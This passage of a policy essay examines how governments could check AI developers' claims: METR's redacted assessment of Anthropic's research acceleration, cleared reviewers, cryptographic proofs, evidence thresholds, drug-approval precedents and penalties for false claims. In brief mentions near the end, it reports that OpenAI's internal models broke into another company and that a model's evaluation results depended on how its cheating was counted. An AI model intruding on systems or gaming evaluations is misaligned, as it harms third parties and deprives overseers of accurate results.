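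The public evidence for the 80 per cent is thin. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which is reasonable because people judge their own speed badly.

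But the 12 does not necessarily contradict the 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, progress in research methods rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four times as fast to double that progress. Cotra then raises the estimate from four to about ten, because better methods are only one source of better models and new ideas get harder to find. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The calculation shows that the staff's answers could be right, but it is not independent evidence that they are.

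Others doubt that AI deserves so much of the credit. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55 per cent of the increase. Tadepalli estimates AI's share at below 50 per cent. METR's finding about training compute does not answer this objection, because a company can use much more compute for experiments without using more for its final training runs. However, Tadepalli infers the extra research compute from Anthropic's incentives, and Anthropic's records would show how much it actually used.

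This disagreement matters to a government considering rules. If AI's help to researchers caused most of the acceleration, limiting how a developer uses its own models would slow progress more than limiting chips for experiments. If research compute caused much of it, limiting those chips would be more effective.

### What Anthropic removed and what it told investors

Anthropic removed most of METR's key evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the things METR could not describe included forecasts, important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That may be the assessment's most important finding for a government making plans, but outsiders cannot check it.

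METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Officials should ask evaluators about cancelled checks as well as redactions, because a list of redactions covers only evidence that somebody collected.

Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic amended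 the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

METR's estimate does not show whether Anthropic had already reached that rate. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace from before AI helped much. If that pace was 20 per cent above METR's average, an acceleration of 1.9 would be only about 1.6 by the policy's measure. But AI may already have been speeding up research towards the end of METR's baseline period, which would make 1.9 too low.

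A threshold is hard to check if a company can meet it based on what it expects to happen. The policy presumably allows this so that a cautious developer can introduce safeguards early. But a developer that wanted to impress investors could make the same claim, and no test of its current models would prove it wrong.

### The request from the House of Commons

On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety. The gaps it discusses in British regulation include the lack of legal powers to get access to models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. Nine days later the committee faced both problems itself. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, to ask for METR's unredacted report by 4 December or an explanation of each redaction, as Faisal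 reported in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (2026).

White (2026) refused on the day of the deadline. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, White wrote, but the missing material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White gave this reason for all the redactions without addressing them individually. White also acknowledged in the letter that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

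Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. As of 5 December, the new deadline had not passed.

The committee has little power to force disclosure. It can formally order people in Britain to produce papers, but the House of Commons has not fined anyone for defying it since 1666, and the material belongs to an American company. Congress could do more, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that it subpoena Anthropic.

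### Whether the trade-secret argument holds

Anthropic has a reasonable case against publishing some of the material. A rival that learned which part of training was limiting Anthropic's progress, or how much one technique had helped, could skip months of failed experiments. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar argument on social media but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. If AI is already advancing too fast to be safe, as Anthropic's leaders believe, helping other developers speed up could harm the public as well as Anthropic's business. Developers might also stop voluntarily giving evaluators access if everything the evaluators saw became public.

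Byrne replied that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. That is a little unfair, since a company can worry about both, but Anthropic does gain commercially from its redactions and decided alone what to remove. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The argument for secrecy is also much stronger for some kinds of information than for others. A description of a training technique could help a rival immediately, while a yearly growth rate for research compute would help much less and could settle most of the dispute about AI's share of the acceleration. Secrets lose value as developers replace their models. A developer should therefore give a separate reason and an expiry date for each redaction, so that evidence from October 2026 doesn't stay hidden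 in 2029 because nobody asked for it again.

None of this is a good reason to withhold the material from a government reviewer who does not build AI models and is legally bound to keep it secret. A developer could still fear leaks, but it can reduce that risk by controlling where and how the reviewer reads the material.

### What an official could conclude from the public record

The public evidence makes it likely that Anthropic's models improved faster on benchmarks after October 2025 than before, because all the alternative methods that METR reported gave a figure above 1. It does not show that the company is improving everything twice as fast, because METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, left out this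 qualification when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Anthropic could remove METR's evidence but not change its conclusions, so officials can be fairly confident that they know what METR believed, but less confident that METR was right. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had multiple plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. Brinsa says that not everyone on METR's team agreed with the main estimate. A second group of experts could therefore read the same evidence honestly and reach a different conclusion.

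Anthropic agrees with METR, but this adds little evidence because a finding of rapid progress supports Anthropic's case for a slowdown and may also appeal to investors. The redactions do not show that the hidden evidence is weak, since the developers with the strongest models may have the most to lose from disclosure. But a developer with weak evidence could also say that disclosure would harm it.

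An official could use the public record to justify preparing for faster progress. To justify a benefit that depends on AI having caused the acceleration, someone working for the government would need to see the evidence METR saw.

### Cleared reviewers and reading rooms

The most direct solution is to have a few people with security clearance read the evidence and report their conclusions. Britain did something similar with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined its source code. Huawei paid for the centre, but from 2014 a board led by a senior British security official oversaw the work and published yearly reports. In 2018 the board wrote that it could give only limited assurance that the risks from Huawei's equipment were under control. The public did not see any of the code but learned that the checks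 had found serious problems.

The committee and Anthropic could agree on a smaller version. Anthropic already works with Britain's AI Security Institute, so two or three of the institute's researchers could read METR's unredacted assessment and answer written questions from the committee. They could say whether the hidden evidence supports a share of 80 per cent, whether it points to a pace above or below 1.9, and whether a reasonable expert could interpret it differently. Answers like "mostly", "above" and "yes" wouldn't help a competitor much. At least one of the reviewers should be someone who doubted METR's conclusion beforehand, because people cleared to keep secrets won't necessarily question what they read.

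In a reading room, reviewers examine evidence where it is kept. In 2016 the German economy ministry opened one so that members of parliament could read drafts of a proposed trade agreement between the European Union and the United States. They could take handwritten notes, but had to leave their phones outside and could stay for only two hours at a time. Nobody can check a statistical trend by looking at it for two hours, though that might be enough time to read a chapter of a treaty.

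American courts have a better model in software disputes. A judge can let one company's outside experts, but not its own engineers, inspect the other company's source code on a computer without an internet connection. An AI developer could similarly provide an offline computer with the underlying data and standard statistical software. Reviewers could then repeat the analysis with different assumptions and see whether the private measures narrow the range of 1.1 to 2.9. A government security officer would check the results before they left the room.

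Secure arrangements like these place a heavy burden on evaluators. In February METR, which had two security incidents in 2026, published a general account of how it protects confidential information and began its joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such an evaluator is an attractive target, because a thief who got into its systems might learn something about four competitors at once. Locked rooms, separate computers and background checks are also expensive for a nonprofit that depends on donations. A government that relies on an evaluator's work should pay for these protections or lend the evaluator secure government premises.

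The risk of a leak also grows with every extra reader. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the evidence, independently of the others, the chance of a leak would be about 3 per cent with three reviewers and about 18 per cent with twenty people, roughly the size of a parliamentary committee with some of its staff.

### Confidential disclosure to legislators

Unlike technical reviewers, legislators can question ministers, propose laws and ask why a developer's public and private statements differ. But most of them would need expert help to interpret measures of training progress. The business committee is also less well set up to handle secrets than Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members are bound by the Official Secrets Act.

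A legislator who learns something alarming in confidence may also be unable to act on it in public. In 2011 the US senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that the government was interpreting a surveillance law in a way that would anger citizens, but secrecy rules prevented them from explaining how. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the mass collection of phone records. A committee that accepts a confidential report from a developer should therefore agree in advance what it may say publicly. At a minimum, it should be free to say whether the evidence supports the developer's claim.

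Byrne's committee would probably learn more from a short confidential briefing by cleared reviewers than from the unredacted report alone. A briefing would also be easier for Anthropic to accept, since the committee would hear the conclusions without the most sensitive details.

### A public list of redactions

An evaluator can tell readers who will never see the evidence what is missing and how much it mattered. METR did this for its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Sato listed the redactions as further details of the checklist OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None affected METR's conclusions. METR made a similar statement about its exercise with the four developers, saying it found no important redactions beyond those it had noted.

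Even a report without redactions should state whether the developer had the right to make them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes. That is reassuring about this review, but veto power can also discourage evaluators from writing something in the first place.

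METR's list for the November assessment is more worrying because it shows that the missing evidence was central to the conclusions. It also shows why such lists are useful. Without it, readers might have assumed that the index was METR's main evidence, and either trusted the estimate of 1.9 too much or dismissed the whole assessment because of the index's weaknesses.

An agency could ask the evaluator to record a little more detail about each redaction: which conclusion the redacted information supports, whether it points to a higher or lower estimate, who outside the developer has seen it, and when the developer will reconsider the redaction. An entry might read: "Measure of research compute; supports the estimate of AI's share; points to a lower figure; two evaluators have seen it; review in June 2027." Sometimes even this would reveal too much, since METR found some of the redactions hard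 to describe clearly without giving away the information itself.

The evaluator should not have to argue with the developer about each redaction. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A government official who does not need the developer's goodwill should decide whether the developer's reasons for a redaction are good enough.

### Proving which model produced an answer

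Cryptography can settle a narrower question, whether the same model produced all of a developer's reported results, without revealing the model. Huawei's reviewers in Banbury had trouble confirming that the code they examined was the same code that ran in British networks. An AI evaluator has a similar problem when a developer reports scores for a model that nobody outside the company can use. The developer could run a different specialised model on each benchmark and present the results as coming from a single model.

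To show that its answers all come from the same model, the developer first publishes a hash of the model's weights, which will no longer match if anyone changes even one weight. The developer then runs the model on the evaluator's questions and supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each answer. This is a mathematical proof that a computer did a calculation correctly, and it doesn't reveal the secret numbers used in the calculation. The evaluator can check that each answer came from the weights with the published hash, but learns nothing else about them.

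Such proofs take far more computing than producing the answers. In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. An agent that works on a task for hours requires a very large number of such runs. For now, it is more practical to have an inspector rerun a random sample of the answers on the developer's premises, or to use chips that sign a record of which model they ran. Officials then have to trust the inspector or the chip's manufacturer instead of relying on a mathematical proof.

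A proof of this kind would have made METR's index more reliable, because METR did not test the unreleased models itself, but it would not have helped with the estimate of AI's share of the acceleration. The proof shows which model gave an answer, but not whether the model had seen the question in training, how many attempts the developer left out, or why the model is better than the last one.

A simple hash could also make claims about the future easier to check. Anthropic based its November statement partly on what it expected from models that did not yet exist. It could write down the index scores it expects over the next year, publish a hash of the document and release the document when the year ends. Competitors would learn nothing useful in the meantime, and Anthropic could not revise the forecast afterwards. The company should also give the agency a list of every forecast it has hashed,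 since it could otherwise hash ten forecasts and reveal only the one that came true.

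## Deciding what evidence earns what treatment

Even officials who have seen all the evidence will usually be unsure whether the claim is true. How probable it needs to be depends on what the developer is asking for. A one in three chance that a model can automate research may justify paying for a small study of the model, but it doesn't justify exempting the developer from a safety rule.

### How sure officials need to be

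Officials can work out the probability they need from two estimates, both relative to refusing. One is the benefit, B, of granting the request if the claim is true, and the other is the loss, L, from granting it if the claim is false. If the claim has probability p, granting the request brings an average benefit of pB and an average loss of (1 − p)L. The benefit is larger when

p > L/(B + L).

How sure officials need to be depends only on the ratio of the harm if the claim is false (L) to the benefit if it is true (B), so rough figures will do. An exemption from a safety rule might do nine times as much harm if the claim is false as good if it is true (L = 9, B = 1), so officials need to be more than 90 per cent sure of the claim before granting it. A small grant for university researchers to study the model might waste 1 if the claim is false and bring in 4 if it is true (L = 1, B = 4),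 so being more than 20 per cent sure is enough.

How strong the evidence must be depends on how likely the claim seemed beforehand. Suppose officials start at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. Evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The exemption needs odds of 9 to 1, so the ratio must be 81. The small grant needs odds of 1 to 4, so a ratio of 2.25 is enough. If 90 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones pass a test, a pass is just enough to justify the grant. To justify the exemption, the test would need the same pass rate for true claims but a pass rate of only about 1 per cent for false ones.

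Few single tests are that good, but evaluators can combine weaker ones. A test that passes 90 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones has a likelihood ratio of 9. If a claim passes two such tests, the combined ratio is 81, provided the tests' errors are independent.

The starting probability also matters a lot. Officials who start at 30 per cent need a ratio of 21 for the exemption, not 81. Officials should therefore write down their starting figure before they see the developer's evidence, and base it on the share of similar claims that have turned out to be true. They should also get estimates of B and L from people with no stake in the request, since a developer can make almost any grant look worthwhile by promising a large enough benefit.

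### When a false claim is worth making

The starting probability also depends on the reward, because a large reward attracts developers with weak models. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with drug companies that must pay $10 million for a clinical trial. An effective drug passes 80 per cent of the time and a useless one 5 per cent. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, it would gain $40 million on average. When every company applies and useless drugs outnumber effective ones by twenty to one, 56 per cent of the approved drugs are useless, even though the test is the same.

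A developer that expects a penalty for lying has less to gain. If it knows that its claim is false, applying pays on average when

a(R − qF) > c.

Here a is a false claim's chance of passing, R the reward, q the chance that someone later exposes the claim, F the penalty, and c the cost of applying. If an exemption is worth $10 billion, an application costs $50 million and there is no penalty, a false claim is unprofitable only if its chance of passing is below 0.5 per cent. With a $20 billion penalty and a 40 per cent chance of exposure, the expected penalty, qF, is $8 billion. That reduces the expected reward for passing to $2 billion, so a false claim is unprofitable if its chance of passing is below 2.5 per cent. Because there are so many ways to inflate a score, an evaluator could hardly promise 0.5 per cent, but 2.5 per cent might be achievable.

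A deposit may deter false claims better than a penalty, because nobody has to uncover the lie later. If a developer forfeited a $500 million deposit whenever it failed the test, a false claim with less than about a 5.2 per cent chance of passing would lose money on average, even without a penalty. A developer with a true claim and a 90 per cent chance of passing would lose only $50 million on average. The agency should scale the deposit to the size of the request, or only the richest developers could apply.

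Some developers won't know whether their claim is true. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* that an agency can still limit the share of its approvals that are mistakes, if developers apply only when they expect at least to break even. To break even without a penalty, they must pass at least c/R of the time. False claims pass at most a of the time, so they make up at most aR/c of passes. For drugs, Bates and colleagues recommend setting a at a quarter of c/R, which allows up to 25 per cent of approvals to be mistakes, because they think society usually loses more by rejecting an effective drug than by approving a useless one. For the exemption above, where a false claim does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, the limit would be 10 per cent, so a would have to be 0.05 per cent.

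That is probably beyond any AI test, and the calculation assumes that developers judge their own chances correctly. Bates and colleagues note that false approvals would be rarer than their limit suggests, because it leaves out lawsuits and damaged reputations. But a penalty for lying won't deter a developer that sincerely overrates its model from applying.

Applicants can also gain from choosing the size of the test. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) includes this choice in a similar model, and Bates and colleagues point out that a bluffing company would prefer small trials because they are cheap and their results vary more. For example, a model that succeeds on 40 per cent of tasks has a 17 per cent chance of reaching 60 per cent in a test of 10 tasks, but less than a one in ten thousand chance in a test of 100. The agency should therefore set the number of tasks.

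### A ladder of evidence

Officials can publish in advance how they will treat a claim backed by each kind of evidence. The probabilities in this table assume that a claim starts with a 10 per cent chance of being true and that each further kind of evidence triples the odds. Confirmation by an evaluator who confirms 90 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones would triple the odds.

| Evidence | What officials have | Probability | What it could earn |
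|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The developer's word | 10% | A meeting and a place in the queue for testing |
| Documents | A signed claim with full test records and costs | 25% | A small research grant; secrecy during the review |
| Witnessed test | Results on new tasks, with an evaluator watching every run | 50% | A first instalment of larger funding; secrecy for named details for a year |
| Independent repetition | The same result from a second team with its own tasks | 75% | A loan guarantee; a short exemption that the government can easily reverse |
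| Results in use | Outside users achieve the claimed effect in their ordinary work | 90% | An exemption from a safety rule, with an end date |

Real evidence will be less regular than the table. Proof-checking software can take a claim about a theorem from doubtful to practically certain within minutes, while a second team that reuses leaked tasks does not change the odds. Officials also need to calculate how sure they must be to grant each request. If a loan guarantee would lose $200 million on a false claim and bring a net benefit of $100 million on a true one, they need to be at least 67 per cent sure the claim is true, which in the table takes independent repetition.

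Officials can grant secrecy for a few weeks on very little evidence, since they can publish a document later but can't take it back once attackers have it. Long-term secrecy is much more dangerous because it makes false claims harder to expose. In the example of the $10 billion exemption, suppose secrecy cut the chance of exposure from 40 to 10 per cent. The expected penalty would fall from $8 billion to $2 billion, and the evaluator would have to keep a false claim's chance of passing below about 0.6 per cent instead of 2.5. The developer should also have to show that publishing a particular detail would do harm, because evidence that its model is transformative doesn't establish this.

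For funding, *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) gives a formula for how much to pay each time the accumulating evidence reaches a set level. In the simplest case, the level is the likelihood ratio so far. A false claim has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching level 100, so a promise of $2 billion at that level is worth at most $20 million to a developer making one. The government divides each payment by its level and keeps the total at or below the cost of entering. If entering costs $50 million, it could pay $200 million at level 10, another $2 billion at level 100 and another $10 billion at level 1,000, because 20 + 20 + 10 = 50.

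Under such a schedule, a developer with a false claim can't profit on average, even if it stops right after a lucky run. The payments rise steeply, as DARPA's do for quantum computers, because in this model the government can't recover early payments. The guarantee holds only if the evaluator knows how often a false claim would produce each result. Leaked tasks or hidden human help would make good results more common than the evaluator assumed, so the formula can't replace the checks for exaggeration.

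### Exemptions and the cost of waiting

An exemption from a safety rule should require the strongest evidence, mainly because a government can't recall a dangerous model once people have copied it, whereas it can stop paying instalments. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) classifies the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model, or the discovery of more efficient training methods, and warns that governments may not recognise the point of no return. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to be able to halt AI development, a goal many officials don't share. But the argument about copying doesn't depend on that goal, because the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

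A mistaken exemption also often harms people who neither granted nor received it. If a developer skips a safety test and its model helps criminals attack hospitals, patients bear much of the harm, and no refund to the government would compensate them.

Some exemptions are riskier than others. After a 90-day antitrust waiver that lets companies delay their next models, competition can resume, although the companies will remember whatever they told one another. Barnett's worry about irreversible progress even supports such a waiver. If officials think a mistaken waiver would do about as much harm as a justified one would do good, they need to be only a little more than 50 per cent sure that the waiver is justified.

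Developers can object that waiting for evidence also has drawbacks. If the best models' abilities double every four months, they will have more than doubled by the end of a five-month trial, and the government may have lost most of the benefit of acting early.

Drug regulators have accepted a version of this argument. In February 2026 the leaders of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that the default for approving new drugs would be one sound clinical trial with confirmatory evidence, instead of two trials, according to Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*. BioPharma Dive reports that they argued there are now other powerful ways to be confident in a drug. It adds that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had already reached the market after one main trial. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026)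 describes draft guidance from June that appears to widen the use of single trials.

Dropping the second trial could make bluffing more attractive. By Bates and colleagues' figures, a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing one ordinary trial but only about a 0.06 per cent chance of passing two. If testing costs $50 million in total under either rule, a company can expect to profit from submitting a useless drug once approval is worth $2 billion under a one-trial rule, or $80 billion under a two-trial rule. The confirmatory evidence should close part of that gap. But the reason for dropping the second trial applies much less to AI. A second drug trial can take years and needs hundreds of patients, while the British government's twelve runs of its hardest hacking test cost about $2,000 in computing.

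The strength of the argument for speed depends on the request. If officials think a claim is 50 per cent likely to be true, granting the small research grant immediately is worth 1.5 on average (half of the 4 gained if the claim is true, minus half of the 1 lost if it is false). Waiting for a trial that settles the question but loses half the benefit is worth 1, so officials should award the grant now. Granting the safety exemption immediately is worth −4, so officials would do better to wait even if the delay eliminated the whole benefit.

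A developer may reply that these figures understate B, because refusing the exemption would let a rival country reach transformative AI first. If that raised B from 1 to 9, the exemption would require only 50 per cent confidence. But how close the rival is and how much the exemption would help are separate claims that need their own evidence. Intelligence agencies may know more about them than the developer does.

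### Triggers in drug law and company policy

A trigger is the evidence that entitles a developer to special treatment or subjects it to a duty. American drug law deliberately sets a low trigger for one kind of help. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, a company can ask the FDA to designate its drug a breakthrough therapy. To qualify, the company needs preliminary clinical evidence that the drug may be a substantial improvement over existing treatments for a serious condition. The FDA has 60 days to decide. If it grants the designation, the company gets frequent advice, meetings and the attention of senior staff, but the drug must still meet the usual standard for approval.

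Even this low trigger excludes most applicants. In *Decisions on Non-oncology Breakthrough Therapy Designation Requests in 2017–2019*, Poddar, Raggio and Concato (2023), who all worked at the FDA, found that the agency granted 93 of 240 requests, or 39 per cent. Common reasons for refusal included a small or uncertain effect, a poor study design and reliance on analyses that the company had chosen after seeing the data. The FDA granted 47 per cent of requests when no approved treatment existed and 28 per cent when one did. About three quarters of the successful requests included a randomised trial. Eight of the successful requests had failed before the company supplied more data or revised the proposed use.

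An AI agency could offer a similar designation that gives a developer evaluators' time and a quick decision, but no money or exemption. The agency should compare the model with those the government can already buy, just as the FDA compares a drug with existing treatments. The FDA's *Considerations for Rescinding Breakthrough Therapy Designation* (2022) explains that the FDA may withdraw a designation when later trial results are disappointing, the company abandons the project, or a different drug meets the same need. An AI agency would constantly face the third situation, in which a different model meets the same need.

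Developers' own safety policies mostly set out when a developer takes on extra duties, which should require much less evidence than granting it privileges. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development. In 2026 OpenAI acted on a new model because it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, which was a sensible standard for a duty. If extra safeguards do 19 times as much good when they are needed as harm when they are not, a 5 per cent chance that they are needed is enough to justify them. But a developer that "cannot rule out" an ability has not proved that the model has it, so officials should not accept such a rating as evidence for a privilege.

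Companies also interpret their own thresholds. After OpenAI's internal models broke into another company in July 2026, experts disagreed about whether the models had already reached OpenAI's Critical level. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thought OpenAI had to explain itself if the break-in did not count. Another view was that the threshold might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. A government can't use the definition as a trigger if outside experts can't tell whether a real break-in meets it.

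Anthropic's threshold for AI research had a similar problem. Anthropic acknowledged that its original wording could mean either that models improve twice as fast or that researchers are twice as productive, with the second being a much weaker condition, and it clarified the wording in April. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It is reasonable for a developer to revise its safety policy as it learns, but if a government tied an exemption to that policy, the developer could change the conditions of the exemption. The government should instead copy the definition it wants into its own rules and keep that wording even if the developer revises its policy.

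*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself. One indicator requires progress at five times the normal pace for several months. If that period were seven months, OpenAI would make nearly three years' worth of normal progress before the threshold applied. The essay also objects that OpenAI certifies the result itself and has not defined how to measure it. It proposes a halt once models can complete half of the tasks that take skilled people two months, as measured by an independent body.

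An outside measure would be an improvement, but this one is less reliable than it looks. Two months of work is about 350 hours, and METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. Officials would have to specify how to count cheating as well as set the number of hours.

### Twelve years of Makena

The FDA can also approve a drug early, based on an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, and require the company to confirm that benefit with further studies. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long a mistaken approval can last without an end date. The FDA approved it on these terms in February 2011.

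The main follow-up trial of Makena started in 2009, but its last patient visit was in October 2018 (Brennan, 2019, *Makena Withdrawal*). In March 2019 AMAG, which had bought the drug for $675 million, announced that the trial had failed. Among more than 1,700 women, Makena had done no better than a placebo. By then AMAG had taken in more than $1 billion from the drug. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Pressure Mounts for FDA to Reform Accelerated Approval Program* reports an official estimate that Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, had spent about $700 million on it in recent years.

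Even after a failed trial, the FDA took years to withdraw the approval. In October 2019 its advisers voted nine to seven for withdrawal, though five of the six who practised obstetrics wanted to keep the drug available and collect more data. FDA staff proposed withdrawal in 2020, and the owner asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The approval ended on 6 April 2023 (Indian Health Service, 2023). AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* calculates that the withdrawal took more than four times as long as the FDA's original 207-day review.

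Makena was an unusually bad case, but late follow-up studies are common. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the HHS Office of Inspector General reported that 104 of the 278 early approvals between 1992 and 2021 still had unfinished trials in 2022, and that 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its original deadline. The Office estimated that Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with late trials from 2018 to 2021. Some of those drugs may work well, so the $18 billion does not measure waste, but the companies had little financial reason to find out sooner whether they did.

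Congress has since given the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. The agency can use it when a company does not pursue a required study with due diligence, when the study fails, when other evidence shows the drug is not safe or effective, or when the company spreads false or misleading promotional material. The FDA can also require the follow-up study to be under way before it approves the drug. But it must still give the company notice, a meeting and a chance to appeal, and the approval stays in force until the agency acts.

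### End dates and repeat tests

An end date would have made Makena's owner justify keeping the approval, instead of making the FDA justify withdrawing it. AI agencies should set an end date for every exemption and grant of secrecy, perhaps six months away, and renew them only if the developer passes a new test. The main objection, reflected in the obstetricians' votes, is that people may lose something useful because a study is late. The agency can allow a short extension when the delay is not the developer's fault, though a late AI test is much harder to excuse than a late trial with 1,700 pregnant women.

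The renewal test should use new tasks and the developer's current model, and repeat the comparison with the best alternatives on the market.

A loan guarantee can't lapse after six months, because no bank would lend on those terms. The government can release it in parts instead. If it guarantees a $200 million loan $50 million at a time and the second test fails, it has at most $50 million at risk. The developer may have to build its data centre in smaller sections, which costs more, but the extra cost is easier to justify when the claim is uncertain.

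Officials also need protection from pressure to ignore the evidence. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* criticised 3 of 24 early approvals. The FDA had granted all three despite doubts from its own reviewers or advisers. Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals* names Makena as one of them. Another was the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. The FDA recorded 13 meetings with Aduhelm's maker, but congressional investigators counted at least 40. An AI agency should record every meeting with an applicant, and a minister who overrules the evaluators should have to publish the reasons.

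### Penalties, repayment and whistleblowers

American authorities have already punished some exaggerated claims about AI, but mostly lightly. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI. In January 2025 the Commission found that Presto Automation had misled investors about how much human help its AI needed to take restaurant orders, but it imposed no fine, partly because the company was in financial trouble. Prosecutors have also charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with fraud, a more serious step. Fines this small would not deter a developer that hopes for billions of dollars, though the prospect of prison might deter its executives.

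The False Claims Act is a stronger deterrent when a developer asks for public money. It lets the US government recover three times its loss from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal funds, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Suppose a loan guarantee is worth $200 million to a developer and would cost the government the same amount if the claim is false. The developer would owe $600 million if it lost in court. A deliberate false claim stops being profitable once the chance of losing in court reaches one in three, however weak the test.

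The Act has limits that officials should plan for. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a falsehood must be material to the government's decision to pay, so the agency should state in the contract which capability it is paying for and how the developer proved it. Forecasts are also much harder to punish than statements of fact such as "our model completed 46 of these 100 tasks without help", because a forecast such as "our next model will transform medicine" is usually just an opinion, even if it turns out to be wrong. Finally, the Act covers money and property, so it doesn't apply to antitrust exemptions. For those, the agency could state that a knowing falsehood makes the exemption void from the beginning, which would let rivals and customers sue over everything the companies did under it.

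A developer that obtains money with a false claim should have to repay it, but may have no money left. In 2009 the US Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt two years later, and taxpayers lost most of the money. In 2015 the department's inspector general concluded that Solyndra officials had given misleading information about the company's sales contracts, but prosecutors brought no charges. Requiring a deposit, or having an independent bank hold the money until the developer passes the next test, is therefore safer than relying on a promise to repay. The heaviest penalties should apply only to lies and concealed results. If developers faced ruin for honest mistakes, those with promising but uncertain models would stop applying.

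Employees are often the only people who can expose a false claim. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. The Act also protects employees from retaliation. But if a developer exaggerates to get an exemption, no public money is involved, so an employee who reports it may not be protected. California's AI law may not help either, because it mainly protects people who report catastrophic risks or breaches of that law. Confidentiality agreements can also discourage employees from speaking out. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing valuable shares if they criticised the company, which dropped those terms after press reports.

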